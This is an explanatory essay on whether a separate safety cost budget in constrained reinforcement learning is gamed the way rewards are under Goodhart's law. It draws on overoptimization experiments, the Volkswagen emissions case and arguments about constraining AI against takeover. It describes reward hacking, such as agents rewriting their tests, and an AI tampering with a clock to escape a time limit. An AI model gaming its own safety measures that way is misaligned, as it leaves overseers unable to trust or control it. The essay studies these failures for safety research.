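# Does a separate safety constraint inherit Goodhart's law from the reward?

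## Goodhart's law, cost budgets and the question they raise

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to diverge from what it stands for once somebody optimises it. In machine learning, the law comes up mostly with rewards. A reward is a number that scores an agent's behaviour, and training pushes the agent towards whatever raises that number. Where the agent could do harm, designers often add a second number, the cost, which counts harmful events, and require the agent to keep it under a limit. The cost is also an imperfect measure, and it is an open question whether limiting it instead of optimising it protects it from Goodhart's law.

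### From monetary policy to a general rule

The law began as a half-serious remark about central banking. In the early 1970s the United Kingdom and other countries began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each chose the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) that had until then had the steadiest relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalled in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

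At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. Goodhart has described the line as a throwaway, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

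Two decades later, Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an anthropological paper on the auditing of British universities, gave the idea the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The difference between the two wordings matters for a cost limit. Strathern's is about targets, while Goodhart's covers any pressure "for control purposes", which includes a spending cap as well as a growth target. Neither is exact enough to settle a dispute, partly because people now use "Goodhart's law" for several ideas. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits the social scientist Campbell with what seems to be the earlier discovery, that people exploit the metrics others use to judge them. Goodhart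 had instead noticed a statistical inference that stops working when the rules change.

### Four mechanisms under one name

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Each involves a goal G that nobody can act on directly and a measurable proxy M that somebody uses in its place.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. Suppose M equals G plus random error. An option with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive error, so selecting on M also selects for error. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the team will still be worse than its height suggests.

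Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into unusual cases where M no longer tracks G. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, M leaves out terms that are small in ordinary cases but grow as selection moves away from them. In the other, the relation between M and G changes past some boundary, as with the gauge.

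Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, carrying an umbrella will not make it rain. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may be apocryphal, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

This discussion focuses on regressional and extremal Goodhart, because both can arise just from selecting options by their measured value, without any tampering. A cost signal can also suffer causal and adversarial Goodhart (a robot that taped over its own sensor would be a case), but those failures would need an argument about what the agent can do to its instruments. Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional effects to appear first as optimization pressure grows, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Optimization pressure is how strongly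 a search or training process favours options that score well on a given measure. Extremal failures are more worrying than regressional ones for a safety signal, since weak pressure may give no sign of them.

### Maximising under a budget

For example, a robot that delivers parcels in a town might earn a higher reward the sooner each parcel arrives. A sensor on its front logs a near miss whenever something passes too close, and the operator allows at most two logged near misses per hundred trips.

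The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe as the prevalent formalism in the field. At each time t an agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. The action brings a reward r(s_t, a_t) and a cost c(s_t, a_t), and helps determine the next state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected total reward and expected total cost are

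J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

where the discount factor γ makes later events count for less. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the budget, and the policies that stay within it make up the feasible set. Work such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still uses this formulation. Solvers typically use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that turns the problem into maximising reward minus weighted cost.

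The limit applies to an average, so a policy may mix a risky route with a safe one to meet the budget exactly. Altman showed that the best policy sometimes has to randomise in this way. A stricter version requires the limit to hold at every step, and engineers often enforce it with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions.

In either version the definition simply takes c as given. For the robot's operator there are three quantities to keep apart. True harm is what the operator wants to limit and cannot observe, here the number of times per hundred trips that the robot really endangers somebody. Measured cost is the number the sensor logs. Cost error is measured cost minus true harm, so a negative error makes a harmful option look safe. Some invented figures, again per hundred trips and with a budget of 2, show how they interact:

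| Route | Minutes per trip | True harm | Measured cost | Cost error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avenue | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Market street | 24 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Back lane | 20 | 5 | 1 | −4 |

On the market street, the awnings set off the sensor, so the robot rejects a quick route that the operator would have accepted, and the trip takes longer. In the back lane, people step out of doorways to the side, into the sensor's blind spot. The robot takes the lane because it is within budget and is the fastest route. The lane is a false acceptance, an option inside the feasible set whose true harm is above what the operator meant to allow.

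For any option, true harm equals measured cost minus cost error, so an option within the budget d has true harm of at most d minus its error. Its true harm can exceed d only if its error is negative and larger in size than the unused part of the budget. The back lane meets this condition, with one unit of budget unused and an error of minus four.

The example is contrived because the blind spot lies on the fastest route. If it were on a lane that took forty minutes, the sensor would be just as bad, but the robot would never go there.

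### What optimization does to a reward

The reward side has a longer experimental record. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and then supply the reward for training a language model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

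As optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve x(α − βx), where x measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original output. The curve peaks at x = α/(2β) and drops below its starting point beyond x = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later and fell more gently.

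They also worked out the effect of regressional Goodhart alone. If the true score X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected true score rises with the proxy score at a fixed rate, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, it rises half as much as the proxy score. The rate is positive, so under these assumptions more optimization never lowers the expected true score. The gold score did fall in the experiment, which Gao and colleagues attributed mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimization had moved the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. The gold model is itself a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

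Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in decision problems small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended the two in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. So a fair comparison for the cost is a measure that fails often but not always.

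By 2026 the concern had moved well beyond small environments. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey cases that run from padded answers and flattery to agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. They regard these as a structural result of training against a simplified score. In their account, the score has fewer dimensions than the human aims it stands for, and strong optimization exploits the places where that simplification does harm. The model and its evaluator can also adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. They treat safety as one of the aims that the score compresses, alongside truthfulness and helpfulness, which is different from a design that takes safety out of the score and gives it its own budget.

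### Whether the cost fails in the same way

The difference between an error in the reward and an error in the cost can be shown geometrically. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and maximising a reward means going as far as possible in one direction. An error in the reward changes that direction, and past a critical angle the best policy jumps to another corner. Kushwaha and colleagues write the constrained problem in the same coordinates, where the budget is a flat cut through the solid. An error in the cost misplaces this cut without changing the direction.

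That makes it a different mistake, but not necessarily a smaller one. Goodhart's law doesn't exclude limits by definition either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the regulator sets a threshold and permits every state whose M is above it, rather than maximising M. This is a budget with the sign reversed. But the delivery robot gains nothing by reducing its logged near misses from one to zero, whereas it always gains from a little more reward.

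The question, then, is this: given that the measured cost is also a proxy, does it fail under optimization as the reward does?

The answer depends largely on where the pressure on the sensor comes from. The robot is rewarded for speed, and the sensor comes under pressure only because the budget rules out faster routes. The relation between reward and cost error matters too, because a blind spot on the fast lane does damage while the same blind spot on the slow lane does none. The answer also depends on how widely the robot searches. With three routes, the operator can walk each one and check the sensor. A robot that plans its own way through the whole town may end up in places where nobody has tested the sensor and its errors could be far larger than any in the table.

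## The case that a cost signal is gamed like a reward

One view is that the cost signal, like the reward, is an imperfect measure, and that an agent with little cost budget left has as much reason to lower the cost as to raise the reward. Work on reward hacking often treats the safety constraint as reliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still exploit a faulty reward, but assumes that the constraints are well specified.

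### A budget as a price on measured cost

The most direct argument for this view turns the budget into part of the reward. Take the constrained problem of maximising J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, and define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ], with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Imagine that one player picks the policy π to make L large and an opponent picks λ to make it small. If π is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If π is within budget, the opponent can do no better than leave L equal to J(π). The first player therefore does best with the policy that solves the original problem.

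When there are finitely many states and actions, and some policy meets the budget, there is a pair (π*, λ*) from which neither player gains by moving alone. Hold λ at λ* first. The term λ*d is then a constant, so π* maximises

J(π) − λ* J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ* c(s_t, a_t) ) ].

The agent acts as if it had a single reward, r − λ*c. Now hold the policy at π*. The opponent wants to minimise λ times the unused budget, d − J_c(π*), and if any budget is left over, the minimum is at λ = 0. Hence

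λ* [ d − J_c(π*) ] = 0.

This condition is called complementary slackness. If measured cost is below the budget, the multiplier is zero and measured cost drops out of the score, so the multiplier can be positive only when measured cost equals the budget.

The argument about gaming needs one more step. Split the total measured cost into total true harm H(π) and total cost error ε(π), and the agent maximises

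J(π) − λ* H(π) − λ* ε(π).

Avoiding a unit of harm raises the agent's objective by λ*, and so does hiding one from the cost signal. Avoiding harm usually means slowing down or giving something up, so hiding it may well reduce the reward less.

Suppose the operator closes the back lane to the delivery robot. That leaves the avenue and the market street. With a budget of two, the best policy takes each route half the time and averages 27 minutes. Raising the budget by one would bring the average down to 24, so the multiplier is three minutes per trip. In the last column below, lower is better:

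| Policy | Minutes per trip | Measured cost | Minutes + 3 × measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avenue only | 30 | 1 | 33 |
| Market street only | 24 | 3 | 33 |
| Half the trips on each | 27 | 2 | 33 |
| Market street, one near miss fewer in the log | 24 | 2 | 30 |

The robot could reach the result in the last row by keeping away from the awnings, which set off the sensor needlessly, and nobody would object. It could also get there by driving close to the stalls, so that shoppers step out at its side, where the sensor can't detect them. Either way, it saves three minutes a trip.

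With the back lane open, however, the multiplier was zero. The robot was one logged near miss below its limit, so it would have gained nothing from a larger blind spot. The sensor's error allowed a dangerous route, but the robot had no incentive to seek out errors.

### Where the equivalence stops

The first three rows of the table tie, which limits the argument. An agent that only minimises the last column has no reason to prefer the half-and-half policy to always taking the market street, even though the latter breaks the budget. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can solve a constrained problem by finding the right multiplier and then maximising the merged reward. A constrained problem may need a mixed policy, whereas a single fixed reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises. The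 mixed policy maximises the merged reward, but so do infinitely many others, many of which don't solve the constrained problem.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones. It shows that no reward that stays the same over time can express the goals in this class.

This limit does little to protect the cost signal. It concerns ties, and the best constrained policy is still among the policies that maximise r − λ*c. No other available policy can lower the measured cost while giving up less than λ* of reward per unit of cost, because that policy would have a higher r − λ*c and break the tie, as the fourth row does.

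Training algorithms also avoid the difficulty by adjusting the multiplier, λ, during training. Szepesvári shows how λ can rise while the policy is over budget and fall otherwise, while each step improves the policy on the merged reward for the current λ. In his small simulation, the policy kept swinging between its extremes when λ changed more slowly than the policy, and settled down when λ changed faster.

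*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a small language model, GPT-2, with thresholds on several scores. The algorithm updates the model on a single score, a mixture weighted by the multipliers. If a constraint is an inequality, its multiplier can fall to zero once the model meets the threshold and rise again only if the model violates it. The researchers also point out that the convergence results apply to calculations over how often a policy takes each action in each state. The guarantees are weaker when developers adjust a network's parameters directly, as they do with large models. The single score therefore describes each training update well, but it predicts less reliably where training ends up.

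### Selection by threshold

One could also argue that a limit is already a form of selection, so nothing needs converting. In Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold model, which has the same form as a cost budget, the restriction itself is the selection pressure and is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. According to a footnote, using several metrics and restrictions "follows similar dynamics".

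The tighter such a threshold is, the more error it selects. Suppose that true harm and cost error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If a budget admits 90% of options, the average error among them is 0.14 standard deviations below the overall mean. If it admits half, the average is 0.56 below, and if it admits only 1%, 1.88 below. Average true harm falls by the same amounts. A tighter budget therefore still makes the admitted options safer, but their true harm falls only half as much as their measured cost. This is the mild regressional effect that Gao and colleagues worked out for rewards, applied to a cut-off.

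The argument is weak evidence about an agent under a budget. Manheim and Garrabrant make the remark about restrictions in passing, to explain why they keep to one dimension, and do not derive it. A more serious problem is that their regulator only restricts the options to a region. A constrained agent then searches that region for the highest reward, and an average over the whole region is a poor guide to the one option it picks.

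Their model of Campbell's law does include a second party who searches, the agent. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X, and the agent selects states by its own goal multiplied by X, so the model assumes that the agent benefits from the error. A robot rewarded for speed has no term for the error in its reward, and the Lagrangian adds one, −λ*ε(π), only when the constraint is active.

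### Closing one route and opening the next

An operator who found out about the back lane would put it off limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that such repairs tend not to last. His article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an agent whose best option is some undesirable X. If designers add a penalty that rules out X, the agent's next-best option may be the one most like X that escapes the penalty.

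Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalise that. When it turns to cocaine, they penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts thinking about how to research a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine that administers the drug, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty works until the AI becomes a little more capable and has new options.

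Yudkowsky sets out three conditions for the argument to apply. The agent must search by a criterion that options close to a banned one also satisfy. The domain must have too many of these nearby options for anyone to list, unlike noughts and crosses, where a ban on the centre square leaves no near-equivalent. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules define a win.

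A measured cost covers more than a list of bans, since a near-miss sensor also works in lanes the operator has never heard of. The argument still applies to whatever the sensor systematically misses, but its strength depends on why the harmful option scored well. Heroin produces happiness by a route that other drugs share, so blocking heroin leaves plenty of substitutes. Similarly, if the back lane is fast because it runs behind the shops, where people step out of doorways, then other lanes behind the shops will probably be fast too, and the sensor will miss the danger there in the same way. But if the lane is fast through some accident of the town plan, the next-best route could just as well be the avenue.

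The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that nobody was likely to build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He meant this mostly as agreement. Constrained reinforcement learning is fairly close to the design he described, but it uses a measured cost instead of an ad hoc penalty. Yudkowsky preferred an agent that chooses from a set of approved strategies rather than from every conceivable strategy except the banned ones. For the robot, that would mean a list of permitted routes.

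### What happens to attributes nobody measures

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize a related idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value every attribute of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

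The proof is by contradiction. If an attribute missing from the score were still above its minimum in the final state, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that is scored, and get a higher score. The state would then not be final.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers include.

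The model has no safety budget, but the exchange in the proof still works if one is added. Suppose safety consists of clearance in front of the robot and at its sides, and the sensor measures only the front. The budget then sets a minimum front clearance. The robot can still trade side clearance for speed without violating that minimum, and it will do so until no side clearance remains. The budget therefore protects what the sensor measures, but leaves everything unmeasured as badly off as it would be with no budget. This assumes that more side clearance always means less speed. The robot has no such reason to give up an unmeasured attribute that it can preserve without slowing down.

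Whether a minimum is a disaster depends on how low it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value eventually falls below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can go low enough, if and only if a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means that, for every level of value, the feasible states with at least that value form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad.

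In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because an attribute's actual minimum may be harmless. Neth's example is a world whose value is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can go below zero and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if the world started with two units of each, but falls from 6 to about 4.25 if it started with three.

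The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lower bound, and over-optimization can happen on those scales too.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some missing attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the result about minimums, this implies that optimization eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. The condition is easy to accept for safety attributes. A robot that now leaves some room at its sides would be worse if it left none, however fast it became. But Neth stresses that these are long-run results, and they don't show how soon the decline begins.

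Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the agent must keep every attribute missing from its objective exactly where it started, and the objective values the remaining attributes correctly, then any gain in the objective is a gain in true value. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the missing attributes are many and unknown. A constraint can therefore prevent the damage entirely, but only if it covers everything the objective leaves out, which a single cost signal rarely does.

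### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Yudkowsky remarks that people also tend to keep to the letter of a law when they expect no penalty for it, and that outlawing a profitable practice often produces a close relative of it. Limits on car emissions provide a well-documented case. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board explained in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, and manufacturers have to certify that their products meet the emission standards. A car either qualifies or doesn't, and the certificate carries no bonus for a cleaner result. (Volkswagen did advertise its cars as "clean diesel", so low emissions were also a selling point.)

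According to the US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), which draws on the charging documents and a statement of facts, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American standards in 2006. They realised that they could not make one that both met the limit on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough customers. The limit was an active constraint, because loosening it would have allowed a car that sold better.

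Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using published driving cycles. Volkswagen's engineers used software that recognised these cycles and put the car into a mode that met the standard. On the road, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the cars produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. The software was in about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Here the standard is the budget. Measured cost stayed within it, but the cost error (measured minus true cost) was negative and, at its worst, at least 39 times the size of the budget.

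Volkswagen kept refining the software after the cars had passed. Around 2012 some vehicles developed hardware failures, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was putting extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test, using the steering wheel's angle as an additional clue. Cars then spent less time in the mode suspected of causing the failures, but the change did not lower the measured emissions, which were already low enough to pass.

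A second measurement exposed the scheme. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published a study showing that certain Volkswagen cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees misled the regulators about the reason. In September 2015, a week after issuing a notice of violation, the EPA (2015) warned manufacturers that, in addition to running the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use.

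The Volkswagen case shows that limits can be gamed as well as targets. It is weaker evidence about trained agents, because the engineers knew exactly how the test worked and set out to deceive the people who ran it, which makes this adversarial Goodhart. A robot could reach a similar result by trial and error, learning to pass shoppers on its blind side without intending to deceive anyone. Volkswagen is also a single case, famous because the gap was so large, so it doesn't show how often companies under a binding limit comply.

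### A motive but not an amount

These arguments establish that an agent has a motive to game the cost signal when a budget keeps it from a higher reward. The agent gains by lowering its measured cost, and it gains just as much if the reduction is only a measurement error.

The multiplier alone doesn't determine how much gaming results. It gives the value of keeping one near miss out of the log, but not how many near misses the robot could keep out or how much time it would lose doing so. Even a very high multiplier might leave the robot nothing to exploit if the sensor is accurate, while a low one could lead to gaming if the sensor is poor and its blind spots happen to lie along the fast routes.

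## The case that a constraint puts less pressure on its measure than a target does

An agent with a motive to game its cost signal may still game it very little. The opposing view is that a limit gives an agent much less reason to exploit a measure than a target does, and that a measure under weak pressure can be fairly inaccurate without causing trouble.

### Why low enough is enough

More reward is always better for the agent, so training keeps favouring whatever raises the score. Once genuine improvements run out, the score can rise only by exploiting errors in it. The pressure on a cost, by contrast, stops when the policy the agent prefers is already within budget. Lowering the measured cost further then gains the agent nothing, which is why the multiplier on a slack constraint is zero.

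A budget that most ordinary behaviour meets also selects weakly. Best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, keeps one answer in 60,000, equivalent to halving the candidates about 16 times. A budget that nine in ten ordinary options meet removes one in ten, which on a logarithmic scale is about 15% of one halving.

A constraint also works with a less precise measure than a target does. With a reward, any error among the top-scoring options can change which one is chosen, whereas a budget only sorts options into allowed and forbidden. Suppose the delivery robot has a harm budget of 2. One route has a true harm of 5 and the sensor reads 9, while another has a true harm of 0.2 and the sensor reads 1.5. Both readings are far off, but the robot still correctly rejects the first route and may take the second. A sensor that reported only whether the harm was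 over 2 would work just as well.

This advantage holds if each route has to meet the budget by itself. In the standard formulation the limit applies to an average, so the size of the sensor's error matters again. Suppose a route across the station square has a true harm of 4 and the sensor records 3. Both values are over budget, so the sensor classifies the route correctly. But the robot can cross the square on half its trips and take the avenue, which has one near miss, on the other half. The measured average is then 2, which is within budget, while the true average is 2.5, which is over.

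### Bounded goals and the evil genie

The pseudonymous writer titotal (2022) makes a much broader claim for constraints in *Chaining the evil genie*. The essay responds to a familiar exchange about very capable AI. One person proposes a goal, and another describes how an AI could satisfy the goal's wording while causing a catastrophe. The first person adds a constraint, the second finds a loophole, and this repeats until the first gives up. titotal thinks that is too soon, because each loophole may be harder to use than the last. Anyone who concludes that constraints are futile has to assume that the chance of an AI takeover stays high no matter how many constraints there are. titotal calls this assumption the unbeatability hypothesis.

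The argument against that hypothesis is that an AI needs more ability to take over the world under constraints than without them, and with enough constraints it needs far more. Less capable systems are easier to build, so early ones would probably not be able to take over under those constraints.

Several of titotal's proposals depend on saturation. Designers can replace "as cheaply as possible" with a spending cap, and "maximise the probability" with a probability threshold. An AI running a paperclip factory with an order for one paperclip gains nothing by subjugating humanity first. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a similar aim called mild optimization. An AI asked to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, because it isn't trying very hard to maximise its car-painting score.

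titotal would add a time limit and a counter of human deaths that cancels all reward once it registers one. The counter's definitions of "human" and "death" need not be perfect, provided it registers most deaths, since taking over the world without a single registered death would be extraordinarily hard. This is the argument about needing only the right side of the line, in a case where acceptable and unacceptable behaviour are very far apart. A near-miss sensor has a harder job, because a safe route and a dangerous one may differ by a few logged events.

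One commenter, Mauricio, argued that constraints severe enough to make an AI safe could leave it unable to do the long-term planning people want from it. titotal replied that every application would have some constraints that cut the risk drastically, and that even a generous limit, such as a hundred years or a trillion paperclips, removes most of what an AI could gain from a takeover. Another commenter, Chris Leong, expected a few well-chosen constraints to work better than a large number, and predicted an endless contest between ever more complicated schemes and loopholes. titotal welcomed that contest, comparing it to drafting laws and looking for flaws in software.

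Another commenter, Lumpyproletariat, objected that constraints fail together when the same people devise them, giving the example that if a red brick wall has a 50% chance of being breached, adding a blue brick wall behind it doesn't lower the chance to 25%. titotal replied that some constraints clearly make a task nearly impossible, such as having to conquer medieval France in one second, and that people have an advantage over an AI because they build it. The objection looks stronger than the reply for cost signals. A second sensor on the front of the robot would have nearly the same blind spots as the first. One on its side would help a lot, but only an operator who already suspected the problem would put it there.

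titotal's figures for how risk might fall as constraints accumulate (99%, then 90%, then 80%) are illustrations, so the essay gives no evidence about the rate. It also concedes a point that matters more here. A time limit that relies on a computer's clock could fail because the AI tampers with the clock. titotal treats this as a separate problem, of getting the intended goal into the machine, but it is also a case of an agent gaming the measure behind a constraint.

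### Stopping at the proxy point

Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether limits can stop optimization before it does damage. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using DailyDialog, a collection of conversation transcripts. The reward had two components. The first, METEOR, compares the model's line with the line in the transcript by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, an intent score, is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as informing, questioning or directing, and 0 if not.

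The researchers used an average of six other automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality, three for the quality of the wording and three for its diversity. When they trained the model on either component of the reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the turning point its proxy point. Because the two components are correlated, optimizing one also changes the other, so the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs and took its highest point as a joint proxy point. Thresholds from the joint point gave better results than those found for each component separately.

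They compared five ways of training the model, all based on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Variant | What training optimises | Condition on the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A weighted sum of the scores, while staying near the original model | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of both scores to their proxy points | None beyond the objective |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each at least at its proxy point |
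| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each exactly at its proxy point |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the scores | Each at most at its proxy point |

Over five random seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did better on the evaluation score than the other three methods, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. μ-PPO stops putting pressure on a score once the score reaches its threshold, but the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference. ξ-PPO allows negative multipliers, so it pushes a score back down when the score overshoots. The researchers also ran ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, on three seeds, and ξ-PPO was more stable.

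The thresholds had to be about right. When the researchers lowered them by 10%, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. When they raised them by 10%, training pushed both components beyond the point where they were useful, and the evaluation score was also lower.

All-PPO, which only capped the scores, kept them under the caps but did worse than the two variants that had to reach the proxy points. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, and they show a run in which the scores and multipliers swing widely. But All-PPO was also the only constrained variant that still maximised the proxies, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of its weakness came from the instability.

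A safety budget is closer in form to μ-PPO. Allowing at most two logged near misses is the same as requiring a safety score of at least minus two, and a robot that has reached that score gains nothing by improving on it. The μ-PPO result is therefore good evidence that pressure on a measure can stop where the designer wants. But μ-PPO's main objective, staying close to the original model, was fairly harmless, while the robot keeps maximising its speed.

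Finding the proxy points also took information that designers often lack. The researchers used ten initial runs and tracked the true evaluation throughout. They later developed a version that searches for the thresholds during one run of double length, but it also has to query the evaluation during that run, and they acknowledge that all of their methods need some access to the true objective. For the robot, that would mean counting how often it actually endangers somebody, which is what the operator bought the sensor to do.

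The evaluation score is also a limitation. The researchers chose the six metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both components, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether thresholds help once a proxy is known to fail, but not how often proxies fail.

### When the score holds still and the quality doesn't

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their method with a constrained PPO baseline, which was ξ-PPO with one learned reward model instead of two scores. They used a large gold model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments. They trained proxy reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels and optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against each. To set the threshold, they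 ran unconstrained training several times and picked the most conservative of the proxy points they found.

The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimization begins. Training was also unstable, and the length of the model's answers varied unpredictably.

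Many answers can earn the same proxy score, and some are much worse than others. A model held at a fixed score can still move among them. Similarly, under a cost budget, if measured cost stays at d while the cost error becomes more negative, true harm rises and the log doesn't record the increase.

This comparison calls for some caution because Dai and colleagues were testing the method as a rival to their own. They also changed how it bounds the multipliers, since the original version adjusted too slowly for their shorter training runs. Still, a learned reward model is a more realistic proxy than METEOR, and better tuning would not obviously fix the failure they describe.

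Their own method restricts which answers the model may give rather than how high it may score. It estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) would be in the data that trained the reward model. If a token would almost never appear there, the method assigns it the lowest possible value, which steers training away from answers that contain it. In three runs of ordinary PPO, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between answers made only of familiar tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when the answers contained unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50%. With the restriction, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward for all three proxy sizes and ended higher than under any baseline.

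### Limits on distance from ordinary behaviour

The word "constraint" can mean a limit on a measure of harm or a limit on how far a policy may move from ordinary behaviour. People who argue that constraints are safe often take their support from the second kind and apply it to the first.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(a) is the probability that ordinary behaviour gives to an option a, and π(a) is the probability under the new policy, then

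D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / π₀(a) ].

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows quickly when the new policy often does something that was rare before. Developers of language models routinely penalise it during reinforcement learning. They commonly raise the penalty when the divergence exceeds a target and lower it otherwise, which, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, makes the penalty behave like a Lagrange multiplier.

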